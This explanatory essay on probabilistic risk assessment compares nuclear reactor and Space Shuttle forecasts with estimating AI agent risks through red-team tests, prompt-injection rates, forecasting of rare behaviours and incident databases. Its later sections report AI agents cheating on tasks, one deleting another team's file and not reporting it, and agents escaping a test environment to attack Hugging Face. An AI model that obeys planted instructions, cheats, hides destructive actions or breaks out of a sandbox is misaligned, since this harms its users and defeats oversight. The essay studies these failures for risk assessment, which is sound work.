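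The NRC disavowed the study's summary. Two months later, in March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

### Counting the accidents

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 15,000 reactor-years. Published counts of core-melt accidents differ. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, a NASA-funded study by Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, counts three, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl (1986) and Fukushima (2011). Raju adds two at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany, and counts the three reactors that melted at Fukushima separately. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, an NRC report by Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016), compares several other counts, among them Thomas Cochran's, which includes experimental reactors.

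| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benjamin and colleagues | 3 | 15,080 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as three | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Cochran (2011) | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| United States only | 1 | 3,840 | 1 in 3,800 |

Raju counts Fukushima as three accidents because all three reactors contribute their years of operation to the total, while Benjamin and colleagues count it as one because a single tsunami started it. Raju's count is right for estimating how often reactors melt down, but three meltdowns caused by one tsunami are weaker evidence about that rate than three unrelated ones.

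On the first three counts, cores melted 4 to 10 times as often as the 1975 study predicted. If the study's factor of 5 also applied to core melts, its upper limit would be 1 in 4,000. The lowest count is within that limit, and Raju's counts are above it.

But the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl and Saint-Laurent had quite different designs. At a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the expected number of core melts in 3,840 American reactor-years is 0.19, and the chance of at least one is about 17%. One accident in the United States therefore doesn't show that the estimate was wrong.

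Siu and colleagues object to all worldwide rates on similar grounds. Dividing accidents by reactor-years assumes that reactors are interchangeable, but designs, sites and operating rules differ, and owners have made many improvements since 1979. Recent assessments of individual American plants put the chance of a melt between about 1 in 250,000 and 1 in 10,000 per year, with a median of about 1 in 20,000. That median matches the 1975 figure largely by coincidence, because the older study did not estimate the chance of melts caused by earthquakes, fires or floods.

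The argument matters most for new designs. Areva estimated a core-damage rate of about 1 in 1.4 million per year for its European Pressurised Reactor, and Westinghouse about 1 in 2 million for its AP1000. Raju calculates that rates this low are almost impossible to reconcile with the accident record, even if safety had improved exponentially. The older reactors clearly were not that safe, but their accidents can't directly refute a figure for a reactor with different safety systems. The NRC's own *Severe Accident Risks* (NUREG-1150, 1990) gives a stronger reason for doubt. It assessed five American plants and advised caution about any core-damage rate below 1 in 100,000 per year, because analysts may have left events out. The two manufacturers' figures are 14 and 20 times lower than that.

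### What the reactor models missed and what they found

At Three Mile Island, poor instruments in the control room kept the operators from seeing what was wrong. Benjamin and colleagues point out that the 1975 study had not included this problem in its estimate of how often emergency cooling would fail. At Chernobyl, the operators took harmful actions that the risk models of the time did not cover. Models usually covered forgotten steps, which are much easier to list than all the wrong actions an operator might take.

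The tsunami at Fukushima disabled 12 of the plant's 13 backup diesel generators at once. Raju supposes that each generator has a 10% chance of failing in a year. If the failures were independent, the chance of exactly 12 failing would be about 1 in 100 billion.

Benjamin and colleagues classify only Fukushima as a known type of risk. One core melt from a known cause in about 15,000 reactor-years is close to the 1975 prediction, which suggests that the 1975 study went wrong mainly by leaving out some risks. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one accident and on a classification that the researchers made after the accidents had happened.

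Analysts also found real weaknesses using the same models. In the early 1970s, engineers worried most about a large pipe breaking. The 1975 study showed that small breaks could matter more, and that operators' errors and shared causes of failure deserved more attention. The NRC's short history, *The Reactor Safety Study*, credits the study with foreseeing the small leak and the operator error that combined at Three Mile Island. The study identified the right kind of accident but did not get all the causes or the probability right.

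NUREG-1150 listed "station blackout", the loss of all ordinary and backup power, among the main contributors to core damage 21 years before a blackout caused the meltdowns at Fukushima. However, it covered external causes such as earthquakes at only two of its five plants. The study also identified weak points at the Zion plant in Illinois before any meltdown there. When experts reviewed the study, the NRC reported that Zion's owner had committed to changes that would make some of the accident sequences less likely.

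Analysts' estimates were more reliable for parts than for whole plants. Pumps and valves fail often enough for operators to keep statistics, and Siu and colleagues report that later NRC studies found these broadly consistent with the rates in the models. The same was true of four out of five types of safety system, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. Early experts had overestimated how often the disturbances that start an accident would occur. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, conclude that PRA is weakest when used to quantify a plant's total risk. They recommend combining it with statistics on precursors, which are events that could have led to a serious accident but did not.

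### The Space Shuttle before and after Challenger

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and the whole crew died on two of those flights. In January 1986, hot gas leaked past a rubber O-ring in one of Challenger's booster rockets, and the fuel tank ruptured. In 2003, Columbia broke up on its return because a piece of foam from the tank had punctured its wing during launch.

The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, reports that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Benjamin and colleagues collected other estimates, which complete the table:

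| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew on one flight |
|---|---|
| NASA managers, before Challenger | 1 in 100,000 |
| J. H. Wiggins Co., 1982, engineering judgement | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Engineers, before Challenger | about 1 in 100 |
| SERA Inc., 1983, using more data | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first limited PRA, 1995 | 1 in 131 |
| Unpublished analysis, 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs, 2003–2010 | 1 in 90 to 1 in 61 |
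| Actual record | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance of losing two or more shuttles in 135 flights would have been less than one in a million. The chance would have been about 0.8% at a loss rate of 1 in 1,000, the more pessimistic end of the 1982 estimate. Two losses are too few to tell whether the true rate was closer to 1 in 35 or 1 in 100.

The managers had access to better evidence. NASA's range safety officer had found that 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets failed, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets, and that great care might bring the rate slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

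*Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) used NASA's latest probabilistic risk assessment, which drew on 30 years of experience, to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. It put the risk on the first flight at 1 in 12. The risk barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then fell in steps after each accident. By the end of the program, it was almost ten times lower. The estimated risk also rose once, by about 80%, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris struck the Shuttle.

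Benjamin and colleagues also estimate that, just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown without the knowledge gained from the two accidents. If the real risk was still near 1 in 12, the PRA would have put it at about 1 in 60, which is still over a thousand times the risk that NASA's managers estimated.

This comparison relies on hindsight. Analysts who know that foam destroyed a Shuttle will naturally assign foam a high risk on earlier flights. At a risk of 1 in 12 per flight, NASA should have expected about two losses in the first 25 flights. It had one, which fits that estimate but also fits much lower ones.

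### When success looks like safety

Engineers knew before the Challenger accident that O-rings could fail in the cold, and knew before the Columbia accident that foam could damage the Shuttle. Benjamin and colleagues therefore call these risks "underappreciated" rather than unknown. The failure was in judging the probability of scenarios that people had already identified, so better brainstorming would not have helped much.

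Feynman describes how this happened. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring to a depth of a third of its radius. In an experiment, the ring had failed only when cut to a depth of its full radius, so officials said there was a "safety factor of three". But the designers had not expected any erosion, and nobody understood why it varied from flight to flight. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Inspectors treated cracked turbine blades in the main engines similarly, counting only a completely broken blade as a failure. The official investigations of both accidents also cited pressure to meet schedules and budgets, which none of the fault trees included.

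The company using the accounts agent could make the same mistake. If the employee catches three false payments in the first month, a manager might conclude that the approval step works, even though the agent was never supposed to prepare those payments and the next one may be harder to spot.

### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an event has the same probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of a completely clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with that record, set the chance to 5%:

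(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If no events occur in n trials, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the event rate, though the true rate may be far lower. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 at this confidence level therefore takes about 30,000 trials without an event. If one event occurs in that many trials, the limit rises to about 1 in 6,300.

| Clean record | Upper limit it supports | Rate that someone wants to support | Clean trials needed |
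|---|---|---|---|
| 24 Shuttle flights before Challenger's last | about 1 in 8 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 200 reactor-years by 1975 | 1 in 67 | 1 in 20,000 | 60,000 |
| 200 hidden instructions, none obeyed | 1 in 67 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |

Even if the risk of losing a Shuttle had been 1 in 12 per flight, NASA would have had about a 12% chance of completing its 24 safe flights. To support the managers' figure, NASA would have needed to launch a Shuttle every day for more than 800 years without a loss. To support its own figure, the nuclear industry would have needed about four times the operating experience that the world's reactors had accumulated by 2012.

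The last row shows a hypothetical case in which the accounts agent's developer fixes the weakness behind the 20 failures in 200 and repeats the test. Even if the agent had no failures this time, its true failure rate could still be 1.5%. At that rate, if criminals sent 1,000 hidden instructions a year, the agent might obey 15 of them.

Software has an advantage here because a company can run 30,000 automated tests, whereas nobody can run 30,000 reactors. But the rule requires trials that are independent and match the conditions of real use. If the 30,000 test documents are rewordings of 50 basic tricks, they may provide little more evidence than 50 trials, which even with no failures would only support an upper limit of 6% on the failure rate. Similarly, safe launches in warm weather gave NASA little evidence about the risk of launching Challenger on a cold morning. Criminals also don't pick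 documents at random, and one who finds a wording that works will use it again.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Reactor analysts can combine failure rates for thousands of pumps and valves. Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can divide a modern AI model into parts like these. They compare assessing one to assessing a control system that might rewrite its own logic while running. Component statistics, the more reliable half of the nuclear method, are therefore mostly unavailable for the model itself, but analysts can still use them for the ordinary equipment around it, such as a bank's payment system.

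Accident records also go out of date more quickly for AI systems. For the rockets that Benjamin and colleagues studied, the risk of loss typically took about 40 flights to halve as engineers found and fixed faults. The accounts agent's developer might replace the underlying model several times a year. Each new version could remove old faults, add new ones, or do both, as the change to the Shuttle's foam did.

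An even bigger difference is that some AI harms involve people who adapt and look for weak points, which a tsunami does not do. Siu and colleagues note that the published ranges for core-damage rates typically leave out security-related scenarios, so even a perfect match between those rates and the accident record would not show how well PRA predicts deliberate attacks. The poisoned document and the hidden instruction are both attacks, while the double payment is closer to the failures nuclear analysts have practised on.

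Touzet and colleagues looked at nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probabilities with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. Developers can't yet give such guarantees about what happens inside an AI model. But a company using an AI agent can set some outside the model, for example by having its bank refuse to send more than €20,000 a day on the agent's instructions, regardless of the agent's reasoning.

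Wisakanto and colleagues accept that AI lacks the failure data that PRA normally uses, but argue that structured reasoning is still worthwhile if assessors choose broad bands instead of precise rates and write down their evidence and assumptions. The nuclear record gives this some support. All the worldwide rates in the table of reactor accidents fall in the same tenfold band, so the dispute over how to count Fukushima would not have changed the score. The 1975 prediction falls one band lower. NASA's managers, though, were wrong by about three bands, so using broad bands would not have corrected their estimate. Assessors of AI have no component data and must also consider attackers, so an error of more than one band seems quite possible even if they are careful.

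Benjamin and colleagues suggest adding a margin for risks the analysis has missed. They find that the total risk of a complex system with little or no operating experience is typically about five times the known risk. It can be ten times the known risk when an organisation builds new technology under extreme time pressure and gives safety a low priority. With these factors, the accounts agent's 1% yearly chance of losing €200,000 to a hidden instruction would become 5% or 10%. Both factors depend on the assumption that the known risk already agrees with experience of similar systems, which nobody can yet check for this agent. The company could still ask whether it would switch the agent on at 10%, as long as it didn't treat 10% as the worst case.

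## Using test results and incident records to check the estimates

The accounts agent has no accident record yet, but the company can test it with attacks and review incidents involving similar agents. Suppose it hires a red team, testers who play the attackers, to try the poisoned-document scenario. The testers plant 200 forged letters in the agent's store of correspondence, and 60 of them get the agent to prepare a payment to the wrong account.

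Like the earlier 10% for hidden instructions, this 30% describes one step and is not the probability of a theft. If the yearly chance that a criminal gets such a letter into the store is 0.2, and the chance that the employee and the bank let the payment through is 0.5, the yearly probability of a loss is

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03

or 3%. Even the middle number holds only for the red team's own letters, one version of the model and the safeguards that were on that day. Other steps need other evidence:

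| Evidence | What it can inform | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team attacks on the agent | How often an attack produces a false payment | How many criminals will try, and whether the money leaves |
| Fake payments slipped into the employee's queue | How often the employee approves one | How often a real one will arrive |
| AI companies' logs of misuse | Who is trying what | Which attempts succeed |
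| Incident reports | What kinds of loss happen | How many losses nobody reported, and out of how much use |

### Extrapolating from a small test to heavy use

A test with 1,000 documents can easily miss a failure that would turn up among a million. If none of the 1,000 documents produces a failure, an assessor who only counts failures must rely on the rule of three, which can't rule out a failure rate as high as 0.3%. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a test with no failures.

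The researchers measured each query's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model misbehaves if it receives that query once. An agent might obey a particular hidden instruction only once in 1,000 runs, so a single run would almost certainly count as a pass. For some behaviours, they calculated this chance directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words. For others, they had the model answer the same query 100 or 500 times.

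Much of the danger comes from the few riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n reaches, which is roughly what to expect from the worst of n queries. Jones and colleagues convert each probability p to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

For the riskiest queries, this score rises almost linearly with the logarithm of n, as expected from extreme value theory. The researchers fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend that line.

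Suppose that in the company's test, one document in 100 fools the agent at least 0.1% of the time, and one in 1,000 fools it at least 1% of the time. The values of −ln Q are then 6.91 and 4.61, so ten times as many documents multiply −ln Q by two-thirds. Continuing the pattern gives:

| Number of documents | −ln Q | Chance that the worst one works |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% |
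| 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% |

A criminal who found the worst of 100,000 documents and sent it ten times would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, tested the method by looking at whether Claude models would reveal how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. When they went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of forecasts were that close. Their forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

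Each likelihood band in the PRA for AI framework spans a factor of ten, so most of these forecasts would put the step in the right band or one next to it. But most of the experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, because that took little computation. In a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing the crucial ingredient, the forecasts correctly predicted when the worst query would work more than half the time in 75% of cases.

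The method assumes that the queries in use resemble those in the test. A new kind of customer, a new tool or an update to the model could change the line. Criminals also rewrite letters that fail, whereas the simulated attackers in the misuse experiments did not adapt. And if the test contains only typed letters, extending the line will not reveal any failures specific to scanned handwriting.

Forecasting harm from a widely used model can also require extrapolating further than the researchers checked. They checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, but a popular model receives billions of queries a day. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold increase.

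### Predictions compared with behaviour after release

OpenAI has compared predictions made from test data with how its models behaved after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about having used a tool. After the release, the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations with the new model.

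Researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series and compared their predictions with the results. Three of the comparisons were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results, although they had improved the procedure after the model's release.

When the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. OpenAI's usual alternative is a set of difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. On the categories that both methods covered, the simulation was right 92% of the time. The difficult prompts were right 54% of the time, which is little better than chance, so they appear to be a poor guide to how often a new model will misbehave.

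The predicted rates were mostly within a factor of two to five of the real ones, and the correlation between them was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, so even a forecaster who repeats last year's figures can get a high one. For GPT-5.4, assuming that nothing would change did about as well overall as the simulation. The simulation was more accurate than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories. Among the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8, but nobody knows before a release which categories will change that much.

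The least accurate prediction was for "calculator hacking", a form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially in how the model's tools behaved. They calculate that without those differences, no prediction would have been wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5. A company that tests its accounts agent with a dummy bank connection could make the same kind of error.

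The study left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so it would not have covered an accounts agent. It also counted misbehaviour rather than harm. Outsiders can use the method, though. When the researchers started from a public collection of chats instead of OpenAI's own, the predictions were weaker but still informative.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

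The split-payment scenario instead requires a measure of how often an agent gets around a rule to finish its task. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. One of its tests measures this for 20 models, reporting the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

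| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so the choice of model clearly matters, although small differences in rate may not. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%.

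To get from such a rate to an estimate of harm, the company would need three more numbers:

harmful cases a year = tasks × share of tasks with an opening to cheat × cheating rate × share of cheats that do harm

Suppose the agent handles 50,000 tasks a year, and one in 1,000 offers an opening to cheat like those in the test. A model with a cheating rate of 4.1% would cheat about twice a year. If only one task in 100,000 offered an opening, a model with a rate of 62.8% would cheat about once in three years. The test shows which model is more likely to cheat when given an opening, but the number of incidents also depends on how often the company's procedures allow one.

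How much damage an AI agent can do by cheating on a test depends on the environment it runs in. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were looking for ways to cheat on a cybersecurity test escaped from their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If the agents had been unable to escape, they would not have harmed anyone outside.

For the hidden-instruction scenario, Gray Swan's prompt injection test is more relevant, and its ranking is quite different. A Chinese news report, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), gives the success rates for 15 attacks as 2.3% against Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 64.7% against Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and 94.3% against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. An assessor has to check what such a figure measures before using it in an event tree. If 94.3% is the chance that at least one of 15 independent attacks works, a single attack works only about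 17% of the time.

An average can also hide large differences between attackers. In a public competition that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 2.8% of 5.7 million attempts to break models' safeguards succeeded, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants ever succeeded. The company's risk depends heavily on whether the people writing to its agent are more like those 1,179 or the rest.

Measured rates also depend on who does the audit. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, had 22 models attempt 23 hacking tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful runs. An earlier audit by the American standards agency NIST had found it in 0.3% of logs from Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models, and another study had found it in 3.4% of successful runs. The gap is large, although the audits did not all count the same thing. Strict warnings in the instructions reduced cheating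 from 33.0% to 8.5% of runs, although four models sometimes cheated more after a warning.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to look for cheating in its tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the results lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases.

### What 12,000 attempted attacks can show

Developers can see some attempts at misuse in their logs. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) analysed more than 12,000 attempts from over 20 countries to use AI in cyberattacks.

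They used the data to choose seven typical attacks, including phishing and ransomware, and give more weight to the techniques that attackers tried most often. They then used records of past breaches and a study of experts' cost estimates to find bottlenecks, the stages that require the most time, money or skill from attackers. They selected 50 hacking challenges to test whether AI could reduce the time, money or skill needed at those stages. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from early 2025, solved 11 of them.

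This data is good evidence for choosing scenarios. Some of the people in it wanted more persuasive messages for business email fraud, so a letter with forged bank details is a plausible threat. The data also showed AI use in stages that most tests neglect, such as gathering information about a target.

The records are much weaker evidence about frequency. Many concern known hacking groups that used Google's own Gemini, and Google's logs don't cover criminals who run open models on their own computers. Most importantly, the 12,000 are attempts. Someone who asks a chatbot about a software flaw may never attack anyone, and Rodriguez and colleagues don't report how many victims lost money. An assessor therefore can't calculate a probability of harm from the 12,000 attempts, whatever denominator they choose.

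### From incident reports to a rate

Incident databases record things that have already gone wrong. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 reports of misbehaving AI agents, collected from public posts and sorted with a language model. About 17% involve destructive actions. The model rated 121 reports (3.4%) as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 41% as having done no real damage.

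The 3.4% figure does not measure an agent's chance of causing severe harm, because people are more likely to post about agents that delete their files than about agents that pay an invoice correctly. The makers also warn that the reports are unverified.

Fumagalli, Nicoletti and colleagues (2026), in *News-Informed Probabilistic Models for AI Risk Analysis*, build a probability model from news stories in an AI incident archive kept by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. After they remove duplicates, a language model identifies the AI system in each story, its purpose, the people at risk, and the hazard and its causes. A program then counts how often these appear together and treats the resulting proportions as probabilities. Users can look up which hazards occur with which systems, or trace a harm back to its causes.

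In one example, a third of the stories about facial recognition described uses that fall under "unacceptable" risk in the EU's AI Act. The model therefore gives this category a probability of 0.333, which is above the 0.3 threshold for marking the technology for monitoring. But the 0.333 is a share of news stories, so it doesn't reflect how many police forces use facial recognition. Fumagalli and colleagues acknowledge that a small or biased set of stories could make the results unreliable. The method seems most useful for finding scenarios, since it can show combinations of causes that a team had not considered.

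To turn a count of reports into a rate, an assessor has to estimate how many cases went unreported and how many companies were exposed:

yearly rate per company = (reports ÷ share of cases reported) ÷ number of companies

Suppose a database lists 12 thefts in a year from companies with accounts agents.

| Share of thefts reported | Companies with such agents | Estimated thefts | Yearly rate per company |
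|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 100,000 | 48 | 0.048% |
| 1 in 4 | 10,000 | 48 | 0.48% |
| 1 in 40 | 100,000 | 480 | 0.48% |
| 1 in 40 | 10,000 | 480 | 4.8% |

The same 12 reports are compatible with rates that differ a hundredfold. Trends in reports are also hard to interpret. If reports double in a year when the number of agents triples, the rate per agent has fallen by a third, assuming victims are as willing to report as before.

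Even a correct rate would not show how many thefts the agents caused, because some of the criminals would have fooled a human clerk with the same letter. If half of them would have, the uplift is only half the rate. Estimating that share would require similar figures for companies that still employ clerks. Investigators may also disagree about a single case, because a log can record that the agent prepared a payment without recording whether the criminal used a forged letter or a stolen password.

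An insurer with 5,000 such customers would be in a much better position. It would know how many companies it covers, and customers who want compensation have a reason to report their losses.

### Updating one step

The company can now use the red team's result to update its starting estimate, or prior, for the chance that a forged letter in the store leads to a false payment. Before the test, the assessors put this chance at 10%, because the agent had obeyed 10% of hidden instructions in an earlier test. They were not sure that this rate would carry over to stored letters, so they gave their estimate only as much weight as a test of 20 letters in which 2 had worked. This prior is a beta distribution with parameters 2 and 18, and it puts a 90% probability on a true rate between 2% and 23%.

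Adding the test results gives

(2 + 60) / (20 + 200) = 62/220 ≈ 0.28

The estimate for the step rises from 10% to 28%, with a 90% range of 23% to 33%. If the other two steps keep their earlier values, the yearly probability of a theft rises from 1% to 2.8%.

With 60 successes in the data, the prior makes little difference. Williams and colleagues smooth their counts by adding half a success and half a failure, which would give 60.5/201, or 30%. The prior matters far more after a test with no successes. If none of the 200 letters had worked, the Williams method would give 0.25%, while the assessors' prior would give 0.9%.

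All this treats the red team's letters as a random sample of the letters that criminals will send. Perhaps they are not. The testers may have known exactly how the store files its documents, or the test copy may have lacked a check that the live system performs. One remedy is to count each test letter as only a fraction of a real one. If ten test letters are worth one real letter, the 60 successes in 200 become 6 in 20:

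(2 + 6) / (20 + 20) = 0.20

| Weight of each test letter | Estimate for the step | 90% range | Yearly probability of a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 28% | 23–33% | 2.8% |
| One-tenth | 20% | 11–31% | 2.0% |
| None | 10% | 2–23% | 1.0% |

Assessors choose the weight by judgement, and reducing it only moves the estimate back towards the prior. That is reasonable if they don't know whether the test result is too high or too low. If they think the testers' inside knowledge made the letters three times as likely to work, they should correct for that directly by counting 20 successes instead of 60. The estimate is then 22/220, or 10%, the same as before the test. Its range would be much narrower, though, and would be too narrow unless the assessors were also sure of the factor of three.

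A more realistic test would be better. The red team could use only what an outsider would know and send its letters to the live agent, while the bank blocks the payments at the last moment. At a weight of one-tenth, the original 200 letters count as 20 real ones, so 40 realistic letters would provide twice as much evidence.

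## How companies and regulators use the estimates, and whether they should

An estimate of 2.8% a year helps the company only if it knows what it would do differently at 1% or at 10%. Developers of the most advanced AI models face the same question about much larger harms. Under a European code, they are now asked to estimate how likely and how severe those harms are before releasing a model, but most of the estimates they publish are in words such as "low" rather than numbers.

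### What the EU code asks for

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by signing a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is the part of the code that covers these duties. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have them. The chapter covers models, not the systems that people build with them, so the duties would not apply to the company with the accounts agent, but they might apply to the developer of the agent's underlying model.

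Before releasing a model, a company that has signed must:

1. identify the large-scale risks that the model could create;
2. write "appropriate" scenarios for each risk;
3. model how those scenarios could lead to harm, using state-of-the-art methods;
4. estimate the probability and severity of the harm;
5. decide whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable, with a safety margin;
6. hold the model back or add safeguards if the risk is not acceptable, then repeat the assessment.

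The chapter allows the estimate to be a range of percentages and euros, an entry in a risk matrix such as "unlikely" and "high", or a single word such as "moderate". AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* calls the modelling and estimation a major advance on current practice and describes the estimates as quantifying probability and severity, but a company could comply without giving any numbers.

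The fifth step is difficult when risks are rated in words instead of numbers. Suppose a developer rates four independent risks "low". If "low" means a 1% chance per year, the chance that at least one of them happens in a year is about 4%. If it means 0.01%, the chance is about 0.04%. Nobody can tell from the four ratings alone whether the overall risk is still low.

The decision depends mainly on capabilities. For the main risks, a company has to define measurable tiers of what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to these tiers is optional. The safety margin must allow for weak tests, for people getting around safeguards, and for how accurate similar assessments have been in the past. Hardly any such record exists for catastrophes. The company must also tell the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable and what foreseeable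 changes would make that reasoning fail.

California's SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their own safety frameworks. A developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its framework, although it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If a law holds companies to their own promises, a company that makes vague promises is less likely to be penalized.

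### What the companies' frameworks contain

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared the published frameworks of 12 companies. None gave probability or severity scores for its risk models, and none stated the most risk it would accept as a combination of the two. These were the 2025 frameworks of four leading developers:

| Company | Scenarios | Numbers and words |
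|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Promised to map the main threat models, but published no concrete scenarios | Capability thresholds in words |
| OpenAI | No concrete scenarios | Defined severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Google DeepMind | No concrete scenarios | "Heightened risk of severe harm", with neither term defined |
| Meta | Scenarios for each catastrophic outcome | Outcomes in words, such as "widespread economic damage" |

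In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a well-defended company network and steals its secrets or holds them to ransom, with no human operator at any stage. Meta paired this scenario with the ability to solve complex hacking challenges as well as a professional. Readers can see what Meta is worried about and what it will test, but not how likely Meta thinks the attack would be once a model passes the test. OpenAI's definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability, so a company could apply it to a 1-in-10 chance of thousands of deaths or to a 1-in-10-million chance.

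Other companies' frameworks included some of the missing elements. The chip maker NVIDIA multiplied likelihood by severity and by how easily people could observe the problem, but apparently didn't connect the result to any scenario. Cohere rated the likelihood of different harms from low to very high, again without scenarios. A framework combining the best parts of all 12 would have scored only 39% for risk analysis, its lowest score across the four areas that Stelling and colleagues examined.

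The reviewers scored only the frameworks, so the scores would miss any estimates that a company made but did not publish. The scores also partly reflect what SaferAI thinks a framework should contain, because the reviewers worked there and took their criteria from earlier work that one of them had led. They disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework that came third, which belongs to the Emirati company G42.

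### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic has since changed its approach. In February 2026 it rewrote its policy and began publishing regular risk reports, which Anthropic (2026) announced as reports that "quantify risk". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gave these ratings:

| Threat model | Rating |
|---|---|
| An AI model sabotages the organisation that uses it | Very low but not negligible |
| AI automates research and speeds up dangerous technologies | Very low |
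| AI helps people obtain known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible |
| AI helps people create new types of such weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

The ratings don't include probabilities. Anthropic sometimes chooses which threats to study by roughly estimating expected damage, and sometimes by reasoning informally. It prioritizes forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by at least 50%. This is a relative increase, so the absolute increase depends on the starting risk. For example, a 50% increase would add 0.05 percentage points to a 0.1% risk and 5 points to a 10% risk.

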